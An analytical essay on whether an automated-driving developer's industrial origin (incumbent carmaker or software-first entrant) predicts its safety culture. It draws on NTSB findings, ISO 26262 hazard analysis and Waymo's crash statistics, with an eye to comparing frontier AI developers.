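# Does a developer's industrial origin predict its safety culture? Evidence from automated driving and its use in comparing frontier AI developers

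## What the question means and how it can be tested

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Two kinds of company have built it. Incumbents, such as Ford, General Motors (GM) and Mercedes-Benz, made vehicles under safety regulation before they worked on automated driving. Software-first entrants, such as Waymo, which grew out of a Google project, are companies whose founding business or founding staff came from software, internet services or artificial intelligence (AI) research. Accident investigators and regulators have examined both kinds. People who follow the field disagree about which kind handles risk better, and some doubt that the distinction matters.

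The reason for asking is mostly practical. Outsiders cannot observe how a company's managers decide whether to delay a launch, but its industrial background is public, so they tend to infer its safety culture from that. People comparing frontier AI developers (companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) are tempted to do the same.

There is some evidence for distrusting both software companies and established manufacturers. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find the preconditions of disaster throughout the information technology sector: cultures of "no bad news", permanent rush, weak internal controls, and a belief that technology will fix human problems. But the title echoes Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers, and one of the paper's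 cases is Boeing, a long-established and very heavily regulated manufacturer. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem of its 737 MAX airliner, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues base their list on what workers and experts in the sector will recognise, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between industries would be.

### Three meanings of origin

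Industrial origin is the industry in which a company, or the parent that controls it, formed its engineering habits before entering its present field. This definition combines three things that could each affect safety differently. The parent's industry affects who controls the budget and what counts as late. The staff's training affects what engineers notice and what they think they have the authority to stop. The engineering method affects how design changes are checked. A carmaker traditionally finalizes a design, validates it and then sells it for years, while a software company releases early and revises.

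Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), shows that a developer's parent company, safety staff, engineering method and hardware can come from different industries. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the company in unusual detail. The parent was a ride-hailing company founded in 2009. The cars were production Volvo XC90s that met all applicable federal standards, and ATG had added its own driving system, which it was improving through repeated trials on public roads. At the time of the crash, the head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management. ATG later hired someone with long experience in aviation safety to run operational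 safety. By 2019, the unit therefore had a software parent, a safety lead trained in aviation, and a software method applied to a carmaker's vehicle. Any prediction of ATG's behaviour from its origin has to specify which of these counts as its origin.

The hire also shows that, unlike a parent company's history, the training of a developer's staff can change within months. If the new people changed how ATG worked, then part of the apparent effect of origin comes from recruitment, which any company can do.

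### Safety culture and the things people mistake for it

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the term "safety culture" in its report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, refers to protection and safety in general rather than to nuclear plants. For companies that build cars or AI models, safety culture can be defined more plainly as the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with speed or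 cost.

INSAG recognised from the start that attitudes are intangible, so an assessor has to work from their visible effects. It also expected every organisation that read its description to answer "But this is what we do already". It therefore proposed more searching questions, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether the rewards for output also depend on safety. In later guidance, the IAEA warned that even comprehensive checks on equipment, documents and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong a safety culture is.

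The Chernobyl accident offers some support for the idea of an industry-wide safety culture. In a later review, INSAG concluded that Soviet regulations had contained many of the necessary requirements but that nobody enforced them. The IAEA volume containing the review also reports a psychological study of the plant's personnel, which found them no better or worse than staff at other Soviet plants. INSAG traced the accident to a deficient safety culture across the whole Soviet nuclear sector, in both design and operation. An observer would have learned more from knowing the plant's industry than from knowing its staff. But INSAG also counted the regulator among the deficient organisations. Every plant had the same industry and the same regulator, so the accident is not enough to establish which of the two mattered, and the same problem arises with cars.

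Long experience of regulation does not show that a company has a strong safety culture either. The IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002) describes three stages. An organisation first treats safety as compliance with outside rules, then sets its own safety goals, and ideally reaches a point where most employees actively work to improve safety. INSAG regards compliance as a prerequisite for the later stages. A carmaker regulated for decades has had good reason to learn compliance, but it may not have moved beyond the first stage.

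Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, uses a rival definition that would change the question. It attaches a safety culture to a type of product or technology, as a body of written and unwritten rules for making decisions under uncertainty. Holtman's example is that car safety engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft designers do. Under this definition, a company that starts making cars joins the culture of car-making, whatever it did before, and the influence of its origin should fade with time.

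People often accept three things as substitutes for safety culture that are easier to observe: the safety management system, published policy and accident outcomes. A safety management system is the formal roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to find, control and review risks. The NTSB divides it into four parts: safety policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the controls still work) and promotion (training and communication). Published policy includes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Among AI developers, it also includes the frontier safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do at set danger levels.

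At ATG, the written rules, daily practice and record of outcomes did not match. The company had a written ban on phone use at the wheel, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras facing the driver. It also had a written requirement for drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the operator in Tempe had never taken one, and nobody asked her to take one after the crash. There was no corporate safety plan. The fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, so the record of outcomes on that road gave little warning. The NTSB found that operator impairment played no part in the crash but still treated the missing drug tests as a sign of a poor safety culture. That seems right, because a neglected rule is evidence about habits whether or not the neglect did any harm that night. Safety culture can also improve before the formal system is complete.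 By 2019 the NTSB saw a real shift in ATG's approach to safety culture, although the company did not expect to finish its safety management system until 2024.

### Level 2 and Level 4

Engineers and regulators grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 set by the standards body SAE International. The two levels that matter most here are partial automation (Level 2) and driverless automation (Level 4). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped service area, and needs no human driver as a fallback. Companies run Level 4 vehicles as fleets. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tells consumers that they cannot buy Level 4 technology and that no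 car on sale drives itself.

Level 2 and Level 4 systems fail in different ways. A Level 2 system depends on a driver's attention, and the research that the NTSB reviewed finds that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. A company that sells Level 2 therefore has to manage millions of drivers whom it does not employ. A company that runs Level 4 has to be right about the software itself, because no driver is ready to correct it. Level 4 test vehicles can share some of the Level 2 risk. ATG was aiming at Level 4, but its cars carried an employee who in effect did the job of a Level 2 driver, so safety depended partly on her attention.

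### What the two agencies can and cannot do

The NTSB investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot compel anyone to adopt them, and a slide by Hart, as the board's chairman, described it as "Not a regulator, can only recommend". Its influence depends on a reputation for accurate findings and feasible recommendations, as an article in TR News observed. The board does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Its reports offer the closest available view of how these companies work internally, because investigators interview staff and read internal records. But the reports are a selective sample, because the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but only significant events on the roads, according to the NTSB's *Who We Are and What We Do*. A company that has had no notable crash may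 therefore never be the subject of a report, however careless it is.

NHTSA has legal authority to set the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, investigate suspected defects and oversee recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares a safety defect and provides a remedy, which may be a software update. The manufacturer files a Part 573 report with the agency that explains the recall, including how and when it decided on it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order* also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems or higher automation.

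The law requires manufacturers to certify their own compliance with safety standards (NHTSA, 2020), and NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. The standards mostly assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, 2025). When the NTSB wrote its Tempe report in 2019, NHTSA had no performance standard for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit a voluntary safety self-assessment, which it would not approve or reject. The states regulate drivers and the use of vehicles on their roads, and their rules vary. Arizona imposed almost no requirements on ATG before the crash, then suspended its testing eight days afterward.

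### Sorting the companies

For seven of the nine companies that matter most to the comparison, the classification is easy.

| Company | Background | Main automated product | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Carmaker | Level 2 | Incumbent |
| GM | Carmaker | Level 2 | Incumbent |
| Mercedes-Benz | Carmaker | Levels 2 and 3 | Incumbent |
| Uber ATG | Unit of a ride-hailing company | Level 4, in testing | Software-first |
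| Waymo | Began as a Google project | Level 4 taxis | Software-first |
| Zoox | AI and robotics start-up, now part of Amazon | Level 4 taxis | Software-first |
| Aurora | Founders from the Google, Tesla and Uber self-driving programmes | Level 4 trucks | Software-first |
| Tesla | Electric-car maker from Silicon Valley | Mainly Level 2 | Disputed |
| Cruise | Software start-up that GM bought | Level 4 taxis | Disputed |

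Tesla's classification is disputed. It sold regulated cars for years before it offered automated driving, so it strictly meets the definition of an incumbent, but many of its founding staff and much of its method came from Silicon Valley. Cruise is also disputed because software people founded it in 2013 and a carmaker controlled it from 2016. Its classification depends on whether the founders or the parent company should carry more weight.

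Six of the incumbents, Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen, worked together on a project that began in November 2013. Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* describes the project's aim as writing safety principles for each level of automation, in coordination with NHTSA. If these companies behave alike, their joint work with the regulator could be part of the reason.

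### What "predict" would require

It would be easy to find some correlation between origin and safety practice. That would not be enough, because origin goes along with other things that an outsider can also look up. Write $R$ for a company's risk practice, $O$ for its origin, $A$ for the automated product it offers and $G$ for the regulators it answers to. Origin predicts in a useful sense only if

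$$\Pr(R \mid O, A, G) \neq \Pr(R \mid A, G)$$

If industrial origin predicts safety culture, someone who already knows a company's product and regulator should be able to guess its safety culture better by also learning its origin. For a company that sells a Level 2 feature to private buyers across the United States, an observer can already guess that the main hazard is the inattentive driver and that problems will show up as NHTSA investigations and recalls. The test is whether learning that the company is Ford rather than Tesla should change that guess. Cruise and Waymo allow a similar comparison because both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same authorities.

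The effect of origin will be hard to isolate because, as the table shows, the undisputed incumbents mostly sell Level 2 systems and the undisputed software-first entrants all work on Level 4. Only Tesla and Cruise depart from this pattern, and the origin of both is disputed. The comparisons that best hold product and regulator fixed therefore depend on the least certain labels.

The sample is also so small that a simple tally of good and bad companies could hardly settle the question, even if everyone agreed on the ranking. Suppose the seven undisputed companies were ranked by the quality of their risk practice and the three incumbents took the top three places. Chance alone would produce that result once in 35 tries, and would put the incumbents in the bottom three equally often, so the probability of a perfect split in either direction is 2 in 35, or about 6 per cent. If one incumbent swapped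 places with the entrant ranked next to it, the probability of a split at least that clean would rise to 4 in 35, or about 11 per cent. The answer therefore has to rest mostly on the details of individual cases, namely what a company knew, when it knew it, and what it did next.

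## The case that established carmakers handle risk better

People who think carmakers handle risk better tend to start with the faults of software companies. In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* (Scientific American, 2024), Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found the California PATH transport research programme, linked the troubles of Cruise and Tesla to a "Silicon Valley culture of 'moving fast and breaking things'". Facebook made the phrase famous as a motto for programmers, who can usually repair a broken web page within hours. Shladover argued that safe systems take patience and close attention to detail, which speed hinders.

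Shladover's best evidence is a comparison between Tesla and two incumbents. Ford and GM use infrared cameras to check that the driver of a Level 2 car is watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot did not, and drivers could switch it on anywhere, including on roads it was not designed for. When Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023, it added some warnings but did not add infrared cameras or restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. The comparison comes close to holding product and regulator fixed, but it shows what the companies built and little about how they decided to build it.

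The evidence on Cruise gives this position less support. Shladover observed that Cruise, unlike the other leading developers of driverless taxis, had no chief safety officer and no effective safety management system. But Waymo, the most prominent of those other developers, is also a software-first entrant.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who advised NHTSA and now teaches at George Mason University, makes a similar criticism. In Autoblog's *Elon Musk's worst nightmare* (2023), she connects "move fast and break things" with a "hypermasculine culture in Silicon Valley" and thinks both encourage companies to gloss over risks. But she does not present carmakers as the alternative. In her essay for IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she warns regulators that car companies habitually excuse bad technology and blame the people who use it. When she explains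 what designers should learn from, as in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she uses aviation as her example.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked with GM, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that "Fake it until you make it has run its course here". He asked Congress to make companies follow the safety standards their own industry had written. He also thought that foreign companies took safety more seriously than many American ones because their home regulators were stricter, which would make regulation the cause rather than industrial origin. Cummings and Koopman support the criticism of software culture, but only Shladover also argues that carmakers do better.

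### Why a company's past might matter

The usual explanation for why a company's past should affect a product it has never made before is what sociologists call imprinting. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations founded in the same period tend to stay alike for decades because their founders build with the techniques and institutions of the time, and routine and vested interests then preserve the result. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the later research in 2013 and described a common pattern in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change.

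The argument is that carmakers formed their habits in an industry where a defect could lead to a lawsuit or a recall of vehicles already sold, so their engineers learned to check, before production began, how a part could hurt someone. When such a company takes up automated driving, much of the work goes through the same staff, paperwork and approval meetings, so the caution carries over. A company that learned to release a program and patch it later lacks this habit.

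Liability law gives carmakers good reason to follow a recognised safety method and keep records. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that a manufacturer in the European Union is liable for damage from a defective product even when it was not at fault. Germany makes an exception if nobody could have avoided or noticed the defect given the state of the art at the time, which lawyers judge by ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. In the United States, a manufacturer has a stronger defence if it can show that it matched or exceeded the industry's best practice.

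The founding dates fit the imprinting argument poorly, however. Ford was founded in 1903 and GM in 1908, but Congress did not require carmakers to notify owners of safety defects until 1966. Tesla, founded in 2003, has always been subject to recall law. If founding conditions determine safety habits, Tesla should be the more cautious company. Marquis and Tilcsik allow for later sensitive periods, so the new laws of the 1960s could have imprinted the older carmakers again. But if a change in the law can change the habits of a sixty-year-old company, a fatal crash can presumably do the same to a young one, as may have happened at Uber ATG. A company's last upheaval would then predict its safety culture better than its origin does.

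There is little direct evidence that the habits carry over. In *Revolution Versus Regulation* (2015), the consultancy BCG described a split that fits the theory. Carmakers were adding automated features step by step, starting with premium models, while technology companies pushed for early trials, in keeping with their culture of rapid prototyping. A simpler explanation is commercial, since only companies that sell cars have premium models to add features to.

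### Hazard analysis under ISO 26262

Defenders of carmakers point mainly to the industry's habit of hazard analysis, which ISO 26262 turns into a fixed procedure. The standard, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including their software.

The analysis comes early, before engineers choose the hardware or write the software. They list what the system is meant to do and consider how each function could go wrong, using prompts such as "unintended", "late" or "more", as Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, describe. They then combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales:

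- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the driving situation arises. It does not measure how often the fault occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the strictest. Schildbach gives a shortcut: if no rating is zero, add the three numbers. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). For hazards of severity S3, the levels are:

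| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Suppose an electronic fault makes a car brake hard at 120 km/h on a motorway, with the road clear ahead and another car close behind. The collision could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Driving in motorway traffic is an everyday situation, so the exposure is E4. The driver behind has very little time to react, which suggests C3. The ratings add up to 10, which puts the hazard at level D.

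An analyst who believed most following drivers would stop in time might choose C2, which would lower the level to C. Engineers do reach both answers, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking under D and others under C. The exposure rating can come from tables compiled by the German car industry, but controllability often depends on experienced testers' judgement, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). A company in a hurry could therefore reduce its workload by making a generous assumption about how well other drivers will react.

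Level D requires a lot of work. The engineers first write a safety goal, for instance that the system must never brake hard without a valid reason. They also specify a safe state, which here could mean switching off the function, and how quickly the car must reach it after a fault. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits level D.

For hardware, Schildbach gives a target of at most 10 dangerous failures per billion hours at level D, against 100 at level C. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, that allows 4 such failures a year across the fleet at level D and 40 at level C. Schildbach notes that finished systems usually do far better than these targets. Engineers can ease the requirements on individual parts if two sufficiently independent parts can each prevent the hazard. For example, a car might brake only when its camera and its radar both report an obstacle, so that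 a fault in one could not trigger the brakes.

Sometimes it is better to limit what the system can do. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) analyses an automated vehicle that follows motorway roadworks and might swerve into moving traffic. That hazard also gets level D, and the proposed safety goal is to limit leftward steering to 3 degrees.

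Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out or fail at random. A bug is a design error, and separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. ISO 26262 therefore regulates how people write and check the code. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), companies must write safety requirements for software, verify individual units, test them together and control later changes. The standard also grades how independent a reviewer must be. At the top grade, the reviewer must come from outside the department that did the work, according to Koopman's *Independence and Safety*.

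All of this still depends on people rating hazards honestly when a lower rating would save money. ISO 26262 also addresses this, with a requirement to "create, foster, and sustain a safety culture" (quoted in Pont, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*). Pont, who works with organisations in several sectors, added that many of them showed little or no sign of such a culture.

### Harm without a malfunction

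A car can also brake for no good reason when nothing in it is broken, for example if its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Drivers call this phantom braking. Cummings reports that NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models by May 2022, and that it affects cars from many manufacturers. ISO 26262 does not cover such a case, because the system is working as built. The perception software learned from examples but handled this situation badly.

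The industry wrote ISO 21448 to fill the gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that come from the limits of a design, and it also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. One of its own examples is an emergency-braking system that brakes because of a false detection. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through how a company could decide what rate of false braking is acceptable. The system should not brake falsely more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country cover $M$ miles a year and have $A$ such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

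$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

With 3 trillion miles and 2 million collisions, $B$ is 1.5 million miles. The company then has to show that its system does at least this well. If false braking happened at random exactly once every $B$ miles on average, the chance of driving $\tau$ miles without seeing it would be $e^{-\tau/B}$. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the company needs

$$\tau = B \ln 20 \approx 3B$$

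or about 4.5 million miles without a single false braking. A large carmaker can manage that. But Koopman puts the human record at about one death per 100 million miles, and the same calculation for deaths gives 300 million miles. Strictly speaking, as Schildbach points out, nobody may change the system during such a test.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) observe that conventional safety engineering, the carmakers' traditional method, assumes the first unit sold is already safe enough and will need no changes apart from possible recalls. They doubt that a developer of self-driving cars could ever test enough to support that assumption.

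The treatment of drivers is another weak point. Controllability is rated for an average driver in a suitable condition. Suppose a fault makes a Level 2 car drift out of its lane on a motorway, with ratings of S3 and E4. An attentive driver can easily correct the steering, which suggests C1 and level B, but a driver who has stopped paying attention may not react at all, which suggests C3 and level D. Research that the NTSB reviewed suggests inattention is likely, so a carmaker that assumes an attentive driver could follow the procedure conscientiously and still underrate the main danger of its product.

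At Level 4, there may be no driver to take control, so most hazards move to C3. Switching the system off is also no longer safe, because the car still has to drive itself somewhere it can stop. Carmakers' experience with airbags and stability control seems to prepare them better for Level 2 than for Level 4.

### Does the discipline carry over?

Defenders of the carmakers can reply that training in looking for hazards before choosing a design matters more than the particular standard, because people with that training can also look for hazards that come from a learned system. The newer standards support this reply. According to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), engineers working under ISO 21448 reuse the hazard identification from ISO 26262 and drop only the integrity levels. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds that ISO 21448 mostly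 refers back to ISO 26262 on how to evaluate risk. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI.

Self-driving cars still have brakes, motors and computers that can fail. In *Debunking AV Industry Positions* (2021), Koopman argues that ISO 26262 applies to all of these, even if it fits the machine-learned parts badly. Koopman and Wagner call it a failure of safety culture when a company uses the immaturity of machine-learning practice as an excuse to neglect established methods in the rest of the car.

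I think the reply succeeds for the method. It is less convincing for the companies.

Schildbach describes ISO 26262 as widely adopted across the industry, but in 2021 Koopman could not find one carmaker that plainly stated its vehicles conformed to it. The nearest case he knew of was GWM, which followed the process chapters but not those on hardware and software design. Suppliers often follow the standard when carmakers pay for it, so both observations may be right. Koopman's *Automotive Safety Practices vs. Accepted Principles* (2018) draws on lawsuits over unintended acceleration to report that, between 2002 and 2010, at least some carmakers discounted faults they could not reproduce and blamed drivers.

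Abbaspour and colleagues trace hazard analysis to aerospace and nuclear engineering in the mid-twentieth century. If carmakers could adopt it from other industries, software companies can too. Carmakers are also adopting habits from software companies. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a review with a contributor from Volvo Cars, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) look for ways to combine the software industry's rapid release cycle with the car industry's safety standards.

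### What the position predicts

If carmakers handle risk better, the difference should be clearest in Level 2 systems, where their experience is most relevant. When the NTSB investigates a crash of a carmaker's Level 2 car, it should find that the engineers had identified driver inattention as a hazard and built in a serious countermeasure, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a limit on where the system works. In comparable crashes involving software-first companies, it should more often find hazards that nobody had analysed. Finding that a carmaker knew about inattention but relied on a warning in the owner's manual would count against the position.

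The number of recalls is a poor test, because a company that looks hard for defects may find more of them. The time between the first signs of trouble and a recall is more informative. If established carmakers handle risk better, their Part 573 reports should show shorter delays and a larger share of recalls started without pressure from NHTSA. Their remedies should also remove the hazard more often, where a software-first company might only add a warning.

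If established carmakers handle risk better, their published safety cases should do better at tracing each hazard to a safety goal and then to evidence, and at naming the standards they meet and the independent reviewers who checked the work. Koopman complains that developers of automated vehicles often claim to follow the "spirit" of ISO 26262 without saying where they depart from it. Such claims should then come mostly from software-first companies.

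## The case that software-first companies handle this risk better

People who favour software-first companies are mostly thinking of Waymo and of driverless taxi fleets. A fleet operator keeps its cars and records every mile they drive, whereas a carmaker sells its cars to people who then drive them and decide whether to report a crash. The operator can also change how all its cars behave with one decision, as Waymo did when it stopped driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Because the operator is responsible for the driving, it can blame other road users for a crash but can't blame a customer for not watching the road.

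Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, calls the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system a "false summit". Waymo argues that a Level 4 system has to be built for the purpose and then has to drive with nobody in the driver's seat, because human supervisors may compensate for problems without noticing. If that is right, the many carmakers that chose the step-by-step route gain little of the experience they need once they remove the driver.

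Waymo is an interested party. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told the news site Axios that the company wanted to counter the idea that better AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends also reward its long head start. Waymo's argument is aimed at rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which use a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo instead uses a separate safety system to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. So software companies disagree about method, and Waymo's lessons describe one company's practice.

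### From a crash to a software release

The main advantage that supporters claim for a driverless fleet is that the company can learn from one car's mistake and correct it in all the others. Suppose a taxi brakes for an emergency vehicle that is not there, and the car behind runs into it. The process that Waymo describes would go roughly like this:

1. **Event.** The collision draws attention to the braking. Had there been no collision, a rider's complaint might have done so, or the Critic, an AI model that Waymo built to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation.
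2. **Log.** Engineers pull the sensor recordings, and automatic labelling tools sort what the car saw.
3. **Simulation.** Engineers recreate the scene. In a simple replay, the car behind would follow its recorded path whatever the taxi did. Waymo uses "closed-loop" simulation, in which other road users react, so the engineers can see whether gentler braking would have prevented the collision.
4. **Software change.** They retrain the driving models with the new examples.
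5. **Regression test.** The new version goes through older scenarios again. This should reveal whether curing the false braking has made the car slower to stop for real ambulances.
6. **Release decision.** Staff compare the results with the company's acceptance criteria and decide whether the new version can go to the fleet.

A carmaker is at the greatest disadvantage in the first two steps. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911, according to the NTSB, and Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day. A carmaker may hear about a crash only when an owner, an insurer or a lawyer gets in touch. Police records would miss many crashes, because about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute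 for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Even a carmaker that learns of a crash may not know whether the driver or the software was steering. Cars that send data back to the manufacturer reduce this disadvantage, but they do not give it a fleet owner's control.

Central control also lets a faulty update reach every car. Koopman warned the journalist David Zipper, for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), that bad software could make a safe car deadly from one week to the next. Koopman wants companies to restart their mile counts from zero after a major update. Cars that share software can also fail together without an update. Many Waymo cars froze at intersections during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, and in April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down across Wuhan, leaving cars stopped even on freeways.

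Most of these advantages come from owning a driverless fleet rather than from starting as a software company, so a carmaker that ran one would have them too. Cruise had them while GM owned it.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for this position is that Waymo's cars hurt people much less often than human drivers do. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77.

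The method comes from a series of papers by the Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, which covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The estimate has changed little since then, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The benchmark starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then adjusts for where its taxis go, since some districts are more dangerous than others. If $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in area $i$, and $h_i$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

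$$B = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

For example, if human drivers had 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and Waymo did three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the benchmark would be 5. Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

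The choice of cities matters too, as Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles show:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

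San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but more than half of the crashes that the benchmark predicts. Leaving it out would lower the overall reduction to about 73 per cent, which is still large.

Some of the exclusions are harder to assess. Waymo leaves out its properly parked cars and any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. Police data on human drivers have the same exclusions, so the rule is consistent, but it could hide a typical fault of automated cars, stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the crash would not count.

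That incident was unusual. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, and it found only one crash, the collision with the child in Santa Monica, in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly share the blame. The pattern fits Waymo's breakdown by crash type, in which injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent and front-to-rear crashes by only 48 per cent. A careful automated driver can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

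Critics have raised other problems with the comparison. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. Cummings objects that remote staff help the cars by an unknown amount. This is a serious objection to calling the software safe, but a weaker objection to saying that the company handles risk well, because the remote staff are part of the company.

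A stronger objection concerns which human drivers Waymo is compared with. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said it wanted a benchmark that reflected a "nominal safe driver", since comparing its system only with drivers at their worst would be too easy a test. The 82 per cent figure compares Waymo with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo explains that it cannot work out the crash rate of sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The figure supports the claim that replacing average driving with Waymo's would prevent injuries, but it does not establish that Waymo drives better than a careful person.

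Until recently, critics could also object that the safety analysis came from Waymo itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the figures who agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but noted that the data were public and "no one else has picked up the baton". In July 2026 IIHS published an outside analysis covering 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal crash reports, then counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, the latter almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The result for all police-reportable crashes varied between cities, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent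 fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

### What the record can show about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the evidence on them is much weaker. After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the highest rate that would still produce such a record at least 5 per cent of the time is about $3/n$. For 271.3 million miles, that is about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Zipper puts the American rate at about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore only just have ruled out the national average.

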